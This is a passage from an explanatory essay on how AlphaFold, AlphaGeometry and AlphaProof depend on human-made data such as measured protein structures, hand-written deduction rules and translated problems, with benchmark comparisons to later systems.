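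The measured structures came from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive where laboratories deposit them. AlphaFold 2 trained on those released by 30 April 2018. For the alignments, the team searched several databases, including one it had built from about 2.2 billion protein sequences. Sequences are also measured by people, but they are far cheaper to obtain than structures.

The team then stretched the structural data through self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own predictions:

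1. It trained a network on the PDB.
2. It used this network to predict structures for 355,993 sequences from a database without structural labels.
3. It kept the predictions in which the network had high confidence.
4. It trained a new network of the same design from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from the predictions and 25% from the PDB.

The first network saw the full alignments, but the second had to reach the same answer from thinned-out alignments and cropped proteins. AlphaZero's network similarly learns to copy its own search, but it also gets a true result from every game. Self-distillation has no such check on predictions that are confident but wrong, and the PDB examples in the training mix are its only link to experiment.

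Jumper and colleagues found that the network reached high accuracy when trained only on PDB data, and that self-distillation improved its accuracy considerably. The extra training data for self-distillation required no new laboratory structures, but the knowledge in it came from structures already in the PDB.

### The CASP14 result and the role of the alignment

CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) is a blind test held every two years. Its organisers give out the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved but not yet made public. In CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 placed the backbone of the median protein within 0.96 Å of the measured position, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method (a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide). On GDT_TS, a scale from 0 to 100 where scores above 90 are on par with experiment, AlphaFold 2's median was 92.4, up from 68.5 for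 the first AlphaFold in 2018.

In *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report that they intervened by hand for a few targets. One was a viral enzyme with 2,180 amino acids, which the organisers had also released in nine pieces. For some pieces, a database search found very few relatives, but a search with the whole chain found many more. The team took the matching columns from the larger alignment and predicted those pieces again. The score for one piece rose from 44.0 to 89.0 and for another from 16.6 to 76.2. The average over all nine rose from 67.4 to 81.6.

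This small test isolates what the alignment contributes, because only the list of related sequences differed. The team later changed the training so that the system could handle the whole chain without help.

AlphaFold's accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and improves little beyond about 100. Removing either of two large databases built from genetic material in environmental samples lowered the mean score on the CASP14 proteins by less than a point, but removing both lowered it by 6.1 points. Most proteins' scores barely changed, while a few fell by more than 20 points. Templates made little difference unless the alignment was missing or had few sequences.

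### How many measured structures it needs

In *OpenFold* (2024), Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues rebuilt AlphaFold 2 with public code and data, and trained it on about 132,000 unique measured structures plus a self-distillation set. They also trained it on fewer measured structures without self-distillation. They scored the results with lDDT, which measures how accurately distances between nearby atoms are predicted, on a scale from 0 to 1.

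The model scored above 0.81 when trained on 10,000 protein chains, or 7.6% of the data, and peaked at 0.83 when trained on all of it. Trained on 1,000 chains, it reached 0.64. The first AlphaFold trained on more than 100,000 chains and had a median score of 0.62 at CASP13, though on different proteins.

In a harder test, the team removed whole families of shapes. These are the scores of the resulting models on a common set of test proteins:

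| Structures in the training set | Mean lDDT |
|---|---|
| All shape families | 0.806 |
| Half of the shape families | 0.786 |
| 10% of the shape families | 0.678 |
| 5% of the shape families | 0.567 |
| Only proteins made mostly of helices | 0.689 |
| Only proteins made mostly of flat sheets | 0.713 |

The network evidently does more than look up similar proteins, since a model that has seen almost no sheets can still roughly place them. But the experiment doesn't show that measurements are almost unnecessary, because each model still had the alignments, which gave it evolutionary evidence about the proteins it was predicting. Ahdritz and colleagues also warn that models trained so briefly don't learn rarer structural elements or the finer physics of folding.

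### Fifty years of deposits

AlphaFold's training set existed because structural biologists had decided to share their results long before anyone could train a neural network on them. Crystallographers began discussing a common archive in the 1960s, when sharing coordinates meant mailing punched cards or magnetic tape. The Protein Data Bank (PDB) opened in 1971 with seven structures, according to *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource*. Deposits were voluntary at first (*The data universe of structural biology*). Today most scientific journals publish a new structure only if the researchers deposit its coordinates and the underlying experimental data (wwPDB consortium, 2018, *Protein Data Bank*).

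By 2021 the archive had about 175,000 entries, but measuring a single structure can take months to years, and most of the human proteome was still not covered. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that decades of effort had produced measured structures for 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. Laboratories supplied AlphaFold's training targets and templates, as well as its test, since CASP depends on newly solved structures.

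### Why self-play could not replace the measurements

A program learning to fold proteins by trial and error would need a reward, and physics could in principle provide an exact one. The program would solve the Schrödinger equation for every atom and follow the chain to its state of lowest free energy, but Bouatta and colleagues call this calculation impossible on contemporary computers. By 2021, molecular dynamics simulations, which approximate the forces between atoms, had folded only proteins of about 10 to 80 amino acids, even on specialised hardware.

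An approximate energy formula could score millions of candidate protein shapes, but an agent trained on it would learn to satisfy the formula, including its errors. Laboratory measurements are trustworthy but far too slow for self-play. AlphaTensor's method of building problems backwards from their solutions doesn't help either. A program can easily generate a random shape, but finding a sequence that folds into it requires the accurate model of folding that is missing.

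Answers in Go and TensorGame are hard to find but easy to check, while checking a protein structure from first principles is about as hard as finding it. As of 2021, DeepMind had not used RL in any disclosed version of AlphaFold.

### AlphaFold 3 and the models that followed

Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, extended the method from proteins to complexes that also contain DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold 3 replaced the structure module with a diffusion model, which learns to recover measured coordinates after random noise has been added to them. To predict a structure, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step.

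AlphaFold 3 dropped much of the hand-built knowledge. It does not treat rotations specially or penalize chemically impossible shapes, and it processes the alignment in 4 blocks instead of 48. It still depends on data in much the same way. Proteins with few relatives remain harder to predict, and some abilities peaked early in training and then declined, most likely because the network was overfitting to the few examples it had. On RNA, for which the PDB had only 1,664 structures by Ahdritz and colleagues' count, AlphaFold 3 did worse than the best CASP15 entry, which had help from human experts.

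AlphaFold 3 also learned from predictions made by an earlier version of AlphaFold. The team added them to the training data because diffusion models tend to generate neat structure in regions where a real protein is disordered. The earlier version draws such regions as long loose loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same.

Later models have pushed this use of predictions much further. *SeedFold* (2025) describes a model with 26.5 million training structures, 147 times as many as its experimental set:

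| Source | Structures | Share of training samples |
|---|---|---|
| PDB, measured | 180,540 | 50% |
| AlphaFold Database, predicted | 3,326,991 | 8% |
| MGnify sequences, predicted | 23,075,211 | 42% |

The extra training data was meant to make up for the loss of built-in knowledge in designs like AlphaFold 3's, since general-purpose transformers generalise poorly from small datasets. Measured structures make up 0.7% of the collection but half of the examples used in training. OpenDDE, an open model from July 2026, uses a similar mix. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) reports a share of 35% to 70% for its main set of PDB structures, depending on the training stage. Both models leave out PDB structures released after September 2021, and OpenDDE's stated reason is to keep test proteins out of the training data. Their extra data is therefore mostly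 predictions from models that were themselves trained on the PDB.

Simulation has begun to supplement measured structures. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports that Boltz-2, an open model in the style of AlphaFold 3, was trained partly on trajectories from molecular dynamics simulations so that it would better capture proteins with several shapes.

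In August 2026 the journalist Mary Randolph reported that DeepMind had dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold team. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, CASP co-founder John Moult says that DeepMind had achieved what it set out to do. Researchers still struggle to predict how proteins switch between shapes and how other molecules bind to them. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's drug discovery spin-off, announced that its new system had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult benchmark of proteins bound to small molecules.

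### Language models without human language

Protein language models work like GPT-3, but their tokens are amino acids. A current example is ESMC, which Biohub (2026), a biomedical research organisation, trained to predict the amino acids in about 2.8 billion protein sequences. Since natural selection tends to remove proteins that don't work, the surviving sequences carry indirect information about folding and function.

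A companion model, ESMFold2, turns ESMC's internal representations into three-dimensional structures. It predicted how antibodies attach to their targets more successfully without an alignment than AlphaFold 3 did with one. The language model seems to have learned much of what an alignment would otherwise provide. Evolutionary data is still necessary, but the model learns from it during pretraining.

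Genome models apply the same idea to DNA. The Arc Institute's Evo 2 (2025) learned to predict the next letter in about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome (2025) learned from laboratory measurements of gene activity in human and mouse cells, and neither model learned from books or web pages.

ESM3, a 2024 protein model from EvolutionaryScale, trained on some natural language as well as protein sequences and structures. The language consisted of function keywords, which are short labels from databases of protein annotations. These keywords are people's descriptions of proteins, so they contain some human judgement, but only about what a protein does.

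*RumiFold* (2026) starts with a general language model and teaches it to fold proteins, using about 1.6 million structures from the PDB and the AlphaFold Database. Training on ordinary language continues throughout so that the model can also answer questions. For questions about structure, such as the distance between two amino acids, a program computes the correct answer from the model's own predicted coordinates and rewards the model for describing its prediction accurately. This reward is exact and takes little compute, but it doesn't measure whether the prediction matches the real protein. The model still has to learn folding from measured and predicted structures.

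### Measurements of molecules, not of people

AlphaGo's human games and AlphaFold's protein structures are both human data. But a network that copies expert moves also copies the experts' mistakes, while the errors AlphaFold learns come mostly from instruments and experimental methods. Imitation can also take AlphaFold further because its examples come from nature, and by learning from them AlphaFold 2 could outperform every human-designed prediction method.

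The PDB's contents depend partly on which proteins researchers chose to study, and most of its structures come from proteins that someone managed to crystallise. AlphaFold 2's predictions reflect some of this selection. Jumper and colleagues say that it generally predicts the structure most likely to appear in the PDB, and at CASP14 it correctly predicted the shape of a pocket for a zinc ion, although it doesn't model the ion. Bouatta and colleagues suggest thinking of it as a predictor of structures under common crystallisation conditions.

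Training data also influences AlphaFold 2's predictions for proteins that switch between two folds. Schafer and Porter (2024), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, used eight such proteins to test a version of the network trained on fewer structures. They attribute AlphaFold 2's success with alternative shapes more to its training set than to general principles of folding.

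The network's knowledge of people is therefore mainly about which proteins they study and how they prepare samples. Modelling what people believe or want has no evident use in predicting where atoms go. AlphaFold belongs near AlphaZero on Rohin Shah's scale of human modelling, although AlphaFold depends on half a century of human measurements and AlphaZero on none. RumiFold belongs much further up the scale because it started as a model of human text.

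## AlphaGeometry: proofs generated by a machine, rules written by people

A program can check every step of a geometry proof within moments, but no program can check a predicted protein structure this way. A system that learns geometry therefore needs no measurements, but it does need theorems to practise on. People have written few geometry proofs in a form that computers can read, partly because geometry is hard to translate into Lean, a general language for machine-checked proofs. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system, generated its own theorems and proofs instead. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) report that it learned from about 100 million of them and then solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for secondary-school students.

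### Adding a point to the figure

AlphaGeometry combines a symbolic engine that applies fixed rules of geometry with a neural network that suggests new points to draw. A simple example is to prove that if a triangle ABC has AB = AC, then the angles at B and C are equal.

The engine starts from the given fact that AB = AC and derives whatever its rules allow, but it runs out of deductions before it reaches the goal. The network then suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC, which gives the engine BD = DC. The triangles ABD and ACD also share the side AD, so all three pairs of sides match and the angles ABD and ACD are equal. Since D lies on BC, these are the angles at B and C.

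Adding a point that the problem never mentions, such as D, is called an auxiliary construction, and finding a good one is usually the hardest part of an olympiad problem. The rules determine what follows from the points already in the figure, but one could add infinitely many others. Earlier programs chose which points to add with templates and rules of thumb that people had written.

The engine has two parts. One applies rules of the form "if X, then Y". For example, if A, B, P and Q lie on a circle, with P and Q on the same side of AB, then the angles APB and AQB are equal. The other part does algebra. It represents the direction of each line as a number, turns statements about equal angles into linear equations, and solves them. From $a - b = b - c$ and $d - c = a - d$, for example, it can deduce that $b = d$, because both are halfway between $a$ and $c$. The two parts alternate until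 neither deduces anything new, which takes between a few seconds and a few minutes.

### Theorems from random figures

The engine also produced the training data, in four steps:

1. A program draws a random figure by stringing together construction actions, such as taking the centre of a triangle's inscribed circle. It drew nearly a billion figures this way, and none came from a problem that a person had set.
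2. The engine deduces everything it can about the figure and records which facts led to each new one.
3. The program picks one conclusion and follows the records backwards to find the smallest set of points and facts that the proof needs. It throws the rest away.
4. The program checks which of the remaining points are necessary just to state the conclusion. Any other point moves out of the problem and into the proof, as an auxiliary construction.

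One example is the theorem that the three altitudes of a triangle meet at a single point. If H is the point where the altitudes from B and C cross, the conclusion is that AH is perpendicular to BC. The statement needs only A, B, C and H, but the proof also uses D and E, the points where those two altitudes meet the opposite sides. D and E were in the random figure from the start. The program deletes them from the problem and makes drawing them part of the solution, so the network gets an example of a problem that can be solved by adding them.

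AlphaTensor's synthetic demonstrations also started from the solution. Starting from the solution is possible in geometry because deducing facts from a figure is much easier than guessing which extra points a problem needs.

The team ran the process on 100,000 processors for 72 hours and got about 500 million examples, of which 100 million were unique. About 9 million involved at least one auxiliary construction. The examples included nearly 20 theorems from an easier collection of 231, but none of the 30 olympiad problems. Most of the synthetic theorems were far easier than the olympiad problems. The longest proof had 247 steps, but only about 0.05% of the proofs were longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof for an olympiad problem.

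### A vocabulary of 757 tokens

AlphaGeometry's language model is a transformer with 151 million parameters. It started with random weights and trained only on machine-generated strings, with no human prose. Each string gives a theorem's premises, conclusion and proof in a formal language with a vocabulary of 757 tokens, where `cong a b c d` means that AB = CD. The language has no words for people, so the model could hardly have learned to model them.

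The team pretrained the network to predict all 100 million synthetic proofs, then fine-tuned it on the 9 million of those that had auxiliary constructions. When solving a problem, the network suggests 32 constructions at a time and the engine tries each one. The program keeps the 512 most promising attempts and repeats the process for up to 16 rounds.

### What each part contributed

The 30 test problems come from IMO contests since 2000. Trinh and colleagues compared AlphaGeometry with versions that lacked one component and with other ways of choosing the extra points.

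| System | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Engine, rules only | 7 |
| Engine, rules and algebra | 14 |
| Engine with constructions suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with heuristics written by people | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry without pretraining | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without fine-tuning | 23 |
| Complete AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The team estimated from contestants' marks that an average gold medallist would solve 25.9 of these problems and an average silver medallist 22.9. The comparison with AlphaGeometry is rough because the contestants read the problems in ordinary language and had a time limit, while AlphaGeometry received a formal translation.

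The engine could find more than half of the 25 solutions by itself, and the neural network added the other 11. GPT-4, which was trained on an enormous amount of human text, added only one when it suggested constructions to the same engine, even with detailed instructions and examples.

The version without pretraining saw only proofs with auxiliary constructions, and it solved four fewer problems. The network therefore seems to have benefited from the other 91 million proofs, which contain only the engine's deductions. Those proofs show what the engine can do by itself, and a useful construction is one that lets this engine continue. The network thus learned to complement rules that people had written.

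AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems when it was trained on a fifth of the data. It also solved 21 when its search kept 8 candidate proof paths instead of 512.

### What people wrote

The title's phrase "without human demonstrations" is accurate, because nobody showed the network a human-written proof. But people supplied the deduction rules, and the engine can prove only what follows from them. AlphaGeometry's rules come from a deductive database that Chou, Gao and Zhang published in 2000. *GenesisGeo* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later system of the same type, lists a comparable set in full in a single table. The set includes the angle bisector theorem, several tests for similar triangles, and Pappus's theorem, which dates from antiquity.

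People also wrote the list of construction actions. In *Newclid*, Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024) rebuilt AlphaGeometry's engine to make it easier to use and extend. LMCRC's documentation describes each action as a function that takes existing points, creates new ones and adds facts about them. One action places a point on the bisector of an angle.

Several of the actions used to build the random figures are concepts that geometers found useful long ago, such as the centroid of a triangle, so the figures were combinations of human ideas. Trinh and colleagues say their random process rediscovered known theorems because of these composite actions.

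The test problems had to be translated too, and only 75% of the IMO's geometry problems fit the formal language, which excludes inequalities, for example. Translation can change a problem slightly. AlphaGeometry's proof of a 2004 problem never used one of the conditions, so it proved a more general theorem than the translated one. The original problem also asked for proof that a point lies between two others, which the more general theorem doesn't guarantee.

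Of the six kinds of human input, AlphaGeometry's training therefore used two: rules and libraries, and design choices. Past olympiad problems served only as a test. The team suggests that the same method could work in other areas of mathematics, given a formal version of the subject, a way to sample random premises, a symbolic engine and a way to trace its proofs back. They add that building a powerful engine for a new area takes deep expertise in it, so even a system trained without human examples may require substantial human engineering.

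### AlphaGeometry 2 and the jobs given to Gemini

AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of 50 problems in a set that covers all the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, while its predecessor solved 27. The average gold medallist would solve 40.9, according to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025). The system also solved Problem 4 of the 2024 contest within 30 seconds by adding one point to the diagram. This contributed to its combined silver-medal score with AlphaProof, which learned by reinforcement learning on problems translated from human text.

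Much of the improvement came from better hand-built parts. The formal language now covers 88% of the problems, up from 66%, because it can express moving points and linear equations between angles or lengths. The new engine took about 3.4 seconds on a benchmark that took the old one almost 20 minutes. It can also prove that two points with different names are the same point, which allows a common technique. To show that the intersection of two lines lies on a circle, one can define a new point where the first line meets the circle, then prove that this point also lies on the second line. The engine alone still solved only 16 of the 50 problems.

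The training data grew to about 300 million theorems, with larger figures and longer proofs. Half of the theorems now involved auxiliary constructions, up from 9%. The team still started from random figures and avoided human problems, partly to keep test problems from leaking into the training data.

All the new networks use the architecture and training software of Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, but not all of them learned from human text. Some started from random parameters and trained only on the synthetic proofs, like the original network. Others trained on mathematical text before training on the synthetic proofs. A third group trained from scratch on the proofs together with diagrams.

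The ordinary Gemini model also translated problems from natural language into the formal language. The team translated several dozen problems by hand as examples for its prompt, and Gemini then translated 33 of 44 correctly. A program drew the diagrams automatically for 43 of the 44. With these additions, the system solved the geometry problem at the 2025 IMO directly from its English text in 20 seconds. But people had translated the 50 problems used for the 84% score.

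### Training from scratch compared with pretraining on mathematics

The mixture of networks allowed Chervonyi and colleagues to test whether human mathematical text helps. A general model also normally uses a much larger vocabulary than AlphaGeometry's and reads ordinary language, so they first had to rule out the effects of these two differences.

AlphaGeometry's developers trained networks of the same design with vocabularies of a few thousand tokens and of 300,000, and the number of IMO problems solved stayed the same. They also converted the synthetic proofs into simple English, with phrases such as "construct points d e f g such that a d g are collinear". A network trained on the English proofs got the same results as one trained on the formal language. A program generated the English, so neither experiment added human data.

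The main comparison used two models with 3.3 billion parameters each. One was a Gemini model that had trained on public mathematics datasets and was then trained further on the synthetic proofs. The other started from random parameters and trained only on the synthetic proofs. The two performed about equally well on the 50 IMO problems. The pretrained model began with a lower error at predicting proofs, but the two models' errors had converged after 200 billion tokens of training.

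The human text thus gave the network a head start but no lasting advantage. Geometry is a favourable case for learning from scratch, though, because a program can generate as much training data as needed. The test may also not be sensitive enough to detect a small benefit. The 3.3-billion-parameter models did no better on the IMO problems than smaller ones, so at that level the score doesn't seem to depend much on the network's quality.

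The pretrained models were still useful in the complete system, which runs several models in parallel and lets them share the facts they prove. The pretrained models tended to suggest slightly different constructions from the models trained from scratch, and combining the two kinds raised the number of problems solved. Chervonyi and colleagues don't report how much of the gain came from the pretrained models, and the networks that saw diagrams helped in the same way. So the benefit may have come from the variety among the models rather than from anything they learned from human text in particular.

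Human text seems to matter more when synthetic data is scarce. In *Euclid-Omni*, Li, Bi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model pretrained on human mathematical text, on only 100,000 synthetic problems. With a new engine, it solved 22 of the original 30 problems. The first AlphaGeometry solved 21 when trained on 20 million synthetic problems, 200 times as many. However, Euclid-Omni's model is much larger, and its engine alone solves 16 problems, compared with 14 for AlphaGeometry's, so pretraining can't explain the whole result.

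### Provers that need no neural network

AlphaGeometry's success also raised the question of how much its neural network mattered. Some evidence came from an algebraic method that Wu Wen-tsün published in 1978. It gives each point coordinates, turns the premises and the conclusion into polynomial equations, and checks whether the conclusion follows. The method needs no auxiliary points, but its proofs are hard for people to understand.

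AlphaGeometry's developers reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran it and solved 15, even though their software couldn't express four of the problems. It solved 14 of the 15 within five seconds each on a laptop. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine together solved 21 problems without any learning. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that the full AlphaGeometry system had missed, bringing their combined total to 27.

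Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) posed a more direct challenge in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, their paper on a system called HAGeo. They kept the idea of adding points but replaced the neural network with random choice. Their program made up to 4,096 attempts at each problem, adding several random points each time, and solved 25 of the 30. They also found an error in AlphaGeometry's published proof of a problem from 2020, where one step assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. Excluding that problem, AlphaGeometry's score falls to 24, one fewer than the random program solved.

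The HAGeo team then added a simple heuristic that calculates the coordinates of candidate points and favours those with an unexplained coincidence, such as a midpoint that also lies on a circle in the figure. This version solved 28 problems.

Random guessing did much better here than the human-written heuristics that AlphaGeometry's developers had tried, which solved 18 problems. A likely reason is that HAGeo's engine was about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and could recognise when two names referred to the same point.

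*Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes TongGeometry, which also began with a stronger engine but used far more human data. Statistics from 196 olympiad problems guided the generation of its training theorems, and existing language models, fine-tuned on those theorems, chose its constructions. TongGeometry was the first system to solve all 30 problems.

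These are the scores on the 30 problems, with and without the part that adds points:

| System | What chooses the extra points | Human text in training | Engine alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Network trained from scratch | None | 14 | 25, or 24 by Duan and colleagues' count |
| Wu's method with AlphaGeometry's engine | Nothing | None | 14 | 21 |
| HAGeo's engine with random points | Chance | None | 15 | 25 |
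| HAGeo | Heuristics written by people | None | 15 | 28 |
| Euclid-Omni | Fine-tuned language model | Yes | 16 | 22 |
| GenesisGeo | Fine-tuned vision-language model | Yes | not listed | 29 |
| TongGeometry | Fine-tuned language models | Yes | 18 | 30 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Several networks | Some of them | 15 | 30 |

The systems had very different amounts of computing power, and with only 30 problems a gap of one or two means little. Most of the problems are fairly easy by olympiad standards, so Duan and colleagues collected 409 harder ones. HAGeo solved 263 of them with 2,048 attempts each, the random-points method solved 204, and AlphaGeometry solved 177. AlphaGeometry was at a disadvantage because the team cut its search from 512 lines of attack to 16 so that it would finish on a 64-processor machine within the time limit.

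Choosing points well evidently helps on harder problems, but it doesn't require a neural network. HAGeo solved 287 of the 409 problems without one when it had 8,192 attempts, while GenesisGeo solved 278 with one. The networks also don't choose especially well on a first guess. Without any search, AlphaGeometry 2's models solved 2 of the 26 IMO problems that required auxiliary constructions when they gave only their most likely answer, and 9 when they gave 32 varied ones.

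The strongest evidence that the network helps comes from TongGeometry's own test of 225 olympiad problems, where its engine alone solved 101 and the full system solved 183. The test problems came from the same pool that had guided its training data, though none appeared in that data.

In geometry, as with AlphaDev's shortest sorting routines, a well-designed search can work without learning. People can write what they know about which points are interesting in a few lines of code, and a network can learn something equally useful from 100 million machine-generated proofs. Neither approach needs text written by people, but both depend on an engine that uses theorems people had already proved.

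## AlphaProof: reinforcement learning on problems translated from human text

AlphaGeometry could generate its own practice problems because plane geometry is a small subject, with an engine that can work out what follows from any figure. DeepMind built AlphaProof for the rest of competition mathematics, where no such engine exists. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof as an agent modelled on AlphaZero that learns to find proofs by trial and error. At the 2024 IMO, it solved three of the six problems and AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth, which gave the two systems a silver medallist's score, the first medal-level result for AI.

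AlphaProof is harder to classify than DeepMind's earlier systems. It found its own proofs, and a program checked every one. But its network was first trained on a large body of human text and then to imitate human proofs, and the problems it practised on came from people.

### Proving a theorem in Lean

Mathematicians write statements and proofs in Lean so that a computer can check them. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Most people write proofs using tactics, commands that each advance the proof by a step, rather than in the full detail that the kernel needs. After each tactic, Lean displays the tactic state, a list of the facts available and the goals that remain.

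Take the theorem that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true, or in symbols $\forall P\,Q,\ P \wedge Q \to Q \wedge P$. This proof uses four tactics:

| Tactic | Tactic state afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | Goal: $\forall P\,Q,\ P \wedge Q \to Q \wedge P$ |
| `intro P Q h` | Known: h, which says $P \wedge Q$. Goal: $Q \wedge P$ |
| `constructor` | Known: h. Two goals: $Q$ and $P$ |
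| `exact h.2` | Known: h. One goal: $P$ |
| `exact h.1` | No goals left |

AlphaProof treats this process as a game. The tactic state is the position, a tactic is a move, and Lean runs the tactic and returns either a new state or an error. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, as each move does in TensorGame, so shorter proofs score higher.

A tactic such as `constructor` splits a goal into subgoals, and the agent has to prove them all. AlphaProof scores a split by its worst subgoal. If a tactic turns state $s$ into subgoals $g_1, \dots, g_m$, the return (the total reward from that state on) is

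$$G(s) = -1 + \min_i G(g_i)$$

The proof above therefore scores −3, the length of its longest branch, although it contains four tactics. If the branches were added up instead, a split into subgoals that need two and eight tactics would score the same as a split into two that need five each. Under the minimum rule, the even split scores −6 and the uneven one −9, which rewards the agent for dividing its work evenly. The theorem also has a shorter proof, `intro P Q h` followed by the general simplification tactic `simp [h]`, which scores −2.

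Lean supplies most of what AlphaZero's learning loop needs, including exact rules and a verifier. It is a slower simulator than a Go board, so the team compiled the most heavily used tactics to C, which made some of them six times as fast, and set a time limit on every tactic. The environment rejects any tactic that uses `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a gap in an unfinished proof. When the agent completes a proof, the ordinary Lean program rechecks the whole proof, starting from the original statement.

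How long a proof is depends on how much one tactic can do, and much of that power comes from Mathlib, the library of definitions, theorems and tactics that people have written for Lean. Problem 2 of the 2020 IMO gives real numbers $a \ge b \ge c \ge d > 0$ that add up to 1 and asks for a proof that

$$(a+2b+3c+4d)\,a^a b^b c^c d^d < 1$$

Hubert and colleagues print AlphaProof's two-tactic solution in their supplementary information. The first tactic cites a theorem from Mathlib, the weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means for four numbers, which gives $a^a b^b c^c d^d \le a^2+b^2+c^2+d^2$. The second passes what remains to `nlinarith`, a tactic that searches for proofs of nonlinear inequalities, with a few hints such as the cube of $a-b$. AlphaProof had to pick the right theorem and find hints that worked, but people had already proved the theorem and programmed the search.

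### Searching through possible proofs

AlphaProof's network is a transformer with 3 billion parameters. It reads the tactic state as text, writes tactics as text, and estimates the return. Since a tactic can be any string, there is no list of legal moves, so the network samples six tactics for each new state. Lean discards the ones that fail, and the search merges any that lead to the same state. When the search visits a state repeatedly, the network samples six more.

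The rule for choosing which tactic to explore has the same form as AlphaZero's, with a different value term:

$$Q = \gamma^{\,T-1}$$

Here $T$ is the search's estimate of how many more tactics the goal needs, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. A tactic that finishes the proof at once has a value of 1, and one with fifty steps to go has a value of about 0.61.

For an ordinary goal, one good tactic is enough, so the search favours the tactic that looks best. When a goal splits into subgoals, the search replaces $Q$ with $1-Q$ and favours the unproved subgoal that looks hardest, because if that subgoal is impossible, any work on the others is wasted.

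AlphaProof grows a single search tree until it finds a proof or a disproof, or runs out of simulations. AlphaZero searches, plays a move, and searches again from the new position because its opponent gets to reply. AlphaProof has no opponent, and Lean can return to any earlier state, so AlphaProof never commits to a step during the search.

### Pretraining on text, then imitating Mathlib

A network with random parameters would write random strings, almost none of them valid tactics. AlphaProof's training loop learns only from successful attempts, so such a network would have almost nothing to learn from. AlphaProof's developers used human data to solve this problem, while AlphaTensor's used synthetic demonstrations to solve a similar one.

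Hubert and colleagues first pretrained the network on about 300 billion tokens of publicly available code and mathematical text, passing over the data roughly 50 times. They excluded all Lean code so that the network would not see formal proofs of test problems, but they acknowledge that the text may have included ordinary-language discussions of old competition problems. They call pretraining an essential foundation for learning from the much smaller amount of formal data.

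They then fine-tuned the network on about 300,000 state–tactic pairs from Mathlib. Each pair contains a tactic state from a human proof and the tactic the person used next. The network learned to predict the tactic and to estimate how many steps remained, based on how long the human proofs went on. AlphaGo had also started by predicting people's moves, though with about a hundred times as many examples.

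The tactics in this dataset total about 5 million tokens, or one for every 60,000 tokens of pretraining text. Fine-tuning also took little compute, about 10 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's specialised AI chips running for a day).

### Why self-play alone could not start

A Go program generates its own practice positions by playing against itself, but a proof attempt starts from a particular statement and can only produce subgoals of that statement. So an agent that practises only on inequalities will never encounter a question about prime numbers.

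Most statements that a program wrote at random in Lean would be trivial, false or useless as preparation for other problems. AlphaGeometry avoided this by drawing random figures and using its engine to find theorems about them. Nobody has a comparable engine for mathematics as a whole, although some researchers have trained small provers from axioms alone in narrower areas.

AlphaProof therefore needed a large and varied supply of statements from somewhere else. People have written huge numbers of mathematics problems in ordinary language but translated only a tiny fraction into Lean by hand, so DeepMind automated the translation.

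### Translating a million problems

Autoformalization is the machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language such as Lean. AlphaProof used a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro fine-tuned for this task.

Experts first translated about 2,500 problems, from basic algebra to IMO level, into Lean by hand. For about 50 of them, they also wrote out their reasoning step by step. The team gave these worked examples to Gemini and had it write similar explanations for the other translations, which produced about 7,000 training examples.

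The next stage used the prover to improve the translator. The translator produced new versions of problems that already had an expert translation, and a low-compute version of AlphaProof tried to prove that the new and expert translations were equivalent. If it succeeded, the new translation joined the training data. After several rounds there were about 70,000 examples. This method didn't need a person who reads both languages to check each new translation, as is normally required.

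The team then used the translator to turn about 1 million human-written problems into about 80 million Lean statements. It generated several translations of each problem and repeated the process as the translator improved. Some problems require finding an answer ("find all n such that ..."), but Lean can only check a definite claim, so the team also collected plausible answers and had the translator include them in the statements.

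Many of the translations were wrong. Shortly before the 2024 IMO, Lean experts checked one of the translator's outputs for each of 50 past IMO problems and judged 60% correct. The rate was 81.3% in algebra and 33.3% in combinatorics.

### Why a wrong translation still trains the agent

Suppose a problem asks for a proof that every prime number greater than 2 is odd, and the translator leaves out "greater than 2". The resulting Lean statement, that every prime is odd, is false. AlphaProof gets a random instruction to prove or disprove each statement. When it has to disprove this one, it can give 2 as a counterexample, and Lean will confirm the disproof. This gives the agent useful practice in finding counterexamples.

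Other mistakes make a statement trivial, and the agent soon stops working on it. Occasionally a mistake creates a different but interesting problem. Lean always checks the proof against the formal statement, not the English, so a mistranslation changes which problem the agent works on but can't teach it an invalid step.
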